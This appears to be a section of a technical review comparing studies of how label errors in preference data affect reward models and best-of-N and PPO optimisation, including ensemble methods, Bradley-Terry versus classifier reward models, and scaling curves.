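With best-of-N sampling, none of the three rules led to overoptimisation when the labels were correct, and only the mean did when 25% were wrong. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with wrong ones. The gain was larger with wrong labels partly because they lowered the single proxy's score. When Coste and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

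The penalty for variance is the opposite of RUNE's bonus for visiting states where the reward models disagree. Exploring those states is useful in RUNE because new labels can be collected there. With a fixed dataset, no labels can be added, so avoiding responses on which the proxies disagree is safer. An ensemble method that does well in one setting may therefore do badly in the other.

Coste and colleagues chose a 25% error rate because human labellers often disagree on about 25% of pairs. But two labellers who make independent errors at the same rate will disagree on 25% of pairs when each is wrong on only about 15%. The study kept the error rate at 25% when it varied the amount of data, so it shows that ensembles help at several data sizes, but not whether errors do more damage when data are scarce.

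### Twelve thousand runs on embeddings

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ran a much larger grid:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Language model that writes the responses | 6 |
| Dataset of prompts | 2 (helpfulness and harmlessness) |
| Way of choosing responses to compare | 3 |
| Error rate | 6, from 5% to 38% |
| Comparisons | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 |
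| Reward model | 3 |
| Seeds | 5 |

These multiply to 12,960, which fits the paper's count of over 12,000 runs. Using frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small language model, made this many runs practical. Each run took less than half an hour on one processor core, and best-of-N sampling with N = 500 avoided training a new policy for each run.

One of the three reward models used the Bradley-Terry formula. The other two were classifiers, one a neural network and the other a set of decision trees. The classifiers were trained on individual responses, each labeled as the winner or loser of its pair, to predict that label. A response's score is its predicted log-odds of winning. This is enough for best-of-N sampling, which depends on the order of the scores but not on the size of the gaps between them.

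The labels came from a gold model with the same kind of noise as B-Pref's noisy teacher, so most errors were on closely matched pairs. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, the classifiers did better because their performance dropped less. The 10% threshold that Rajaram and colleagues cite comes from this result. It is only where the ranking changed in these experiments, and it could differ with another dataset or kind of error.

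In the main comparison of data sizes, which fixed the labeller's rationality at 1, the classifiers performed best at every size from 5,000 to 40,000. If the gaps between gold scores are normally distributed, the published range of error rates implies that about 29% of these labels were wrong, so the classifiers' advantage may depend on noisy labels. An appendix plots the other combinations of size and error rate.

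#### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also tested pairs whose two responses answer different prompts. These cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs. To find out why, they had the gold model rank ten responses per prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the two middle responses or the best and the worst. Using cross-prompt pairs instead helped greatly when the same-prompt pairs came from the middle responses, but made little difference when they came from the best and the worst.

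Their explanation is that responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so the labeller makes fewer mistakes. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies among responses to the same prompt, the same bell-curve estimate implies that switching to cross-prompt pairs would lower the error rate from 29% to about 24%. Because the pairing and the error rate changed together, a study with matched error rates would be needed to tell whether cross-prompt pairs are also more informative. A person might also find it harder to compare a poem with a computer program than to compare two poems, which a gold model's noise formula doesn't capture.

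Each type of reward model used the same settings in every run. This keeps the comparison simple, but tuning might change the ranking. The results also cover only frozen embeddings, gold-model labels and best-of-N sampling, so they may not hold for reward models that take text as input or for policies trained with PPO.

### Changing only the labels

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained all the weights of these models, which took the full text as input. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. The dataset has 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and no response appears in more than one pair.

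The training sets range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each larger set adds prompts in a fixed order, like the nested subsamples for control tasks. Every set has 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covers only two prompts. For each size, Aouad and colleagues tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain. This avoids having to choose a single N, although picking N by gold score uses information that a developer wouldn't have.

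The peak gain closely followed a + b × √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, increasing M from 150,000 to 300,000 provides about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. The theory behind this curve treats the policy as choosing the best of many random responses. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by roughly the standard deviation times √(2 log n).

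For the 0.6-billion proxy with correct labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between data sizes and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish the two for that proxy. It does rule out improvement in proportion to M. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 600 comparisons, which meant one gradient step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Part of the curve could therefore reflect the length of training.

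#### The paired noise test

To measure the effect of label errors, Aouad and colleagues replaced the gold model's labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. For each model size, they kept the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the evaluation responses the same, so these can't explain a difference between the two curves.

They ran this test on the two smaller proxies. These are the shares of variation that the √(log M) curve explained with best-of-N sampling:

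| Proxy | Correct labels | 33.6% changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 98.9% | 96.3% |

The curve kept its shape despite the label errors, although the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the pattern takes more data to become clear when labels are noisy. But a good fit does not measure the curve's height. If errors halved b, each additional comparison would improve the policy half as much, and the curve could still fit perfectly. The loss from the errors is the difference in gold gain with and without them at the same M.

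The label errors also came from the formula that the proxies use to learn, which makes them easier to handle than many human errors. They came from a single random draw, and repeating the test with other draws would show how much the results depend on which labels changed, especially at 600 comparisons, where only about 200 are wrong. Every proxy uses the same learning method, so the test can't rank methods.

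### Do the rankings match those from control tasks?

The studies here and the control studies share few methods beyond the basic Bradley-Terry model, which allows only broad comparisons. The clearest match is in methods that split up pairs. SARA's lead over a Bradley-Terry model was much larger with 20% added errors than with none, and Sun and colleagues' classifiers also improved relative to the Bradley-Terry model as errors increased. But unlike SARA, the classifiers were behind when labels were accurate. SARA's added errors were also uniform, while those in the language study fell mostly on close pairs.

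With language models, as on the button-press task, methods designed for random errors can lose their advantage when errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With 20% of labels flipped at random, Dr.DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, scored 27.4 on a test of following instructions, compared with 25.1 for SimPO, which is not. In another experiment, they flipped labels to favour shorter responses, and Dr.DPO fell below DPO, the standard method, when 20% or more were flipped. On the button-press task, RIME's lead over PEBBLE shrank when the errors moved to close pairs.

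Studies agree less on which label errors do the most harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on 160,800 human-labelled pairs and swapped 30% of the labels. For the smaller model, random swaps changed about 20% of preferences on test pairs, swapping the clearest pairs changed 23%, and swapping the closest pairs changed 40%. Oyen and colleagues found the opposite in synthetic classification, where errors on the clearest examples did the most damage. In the control experiments with RIME, the order of harm varied between tasks.

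In Wu's experiments, the apparent harm from label noise also depends on the measure. Swapping a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but swapping 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Random errors weaken preferences without reversing them, so this gap should shrink even in a reward model that fit the noisy labels perfectly, though Wu treats the smaller gap as a loss of signal. For example, flipping 20% of labels lowers a 90% preference to 74%, and the correct score gap from 2.2 to 1.05. Best-of-N sampling gives better evidence of harm, because its gain shrank as errors increased and disappeared at 50%, even though the proxies' scores kept rising with N.

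Studies define label noise differently, so their error rates need checking before their results are compared. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.757 on a standard test with "50% corruption", meaning that half the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. An arbitrary label is often right by chance. If it names the wrong winner half the time, only about 25% of all labels are wrong, and the score is not directly comparable to Wu's result at 50%, which appears far worse.
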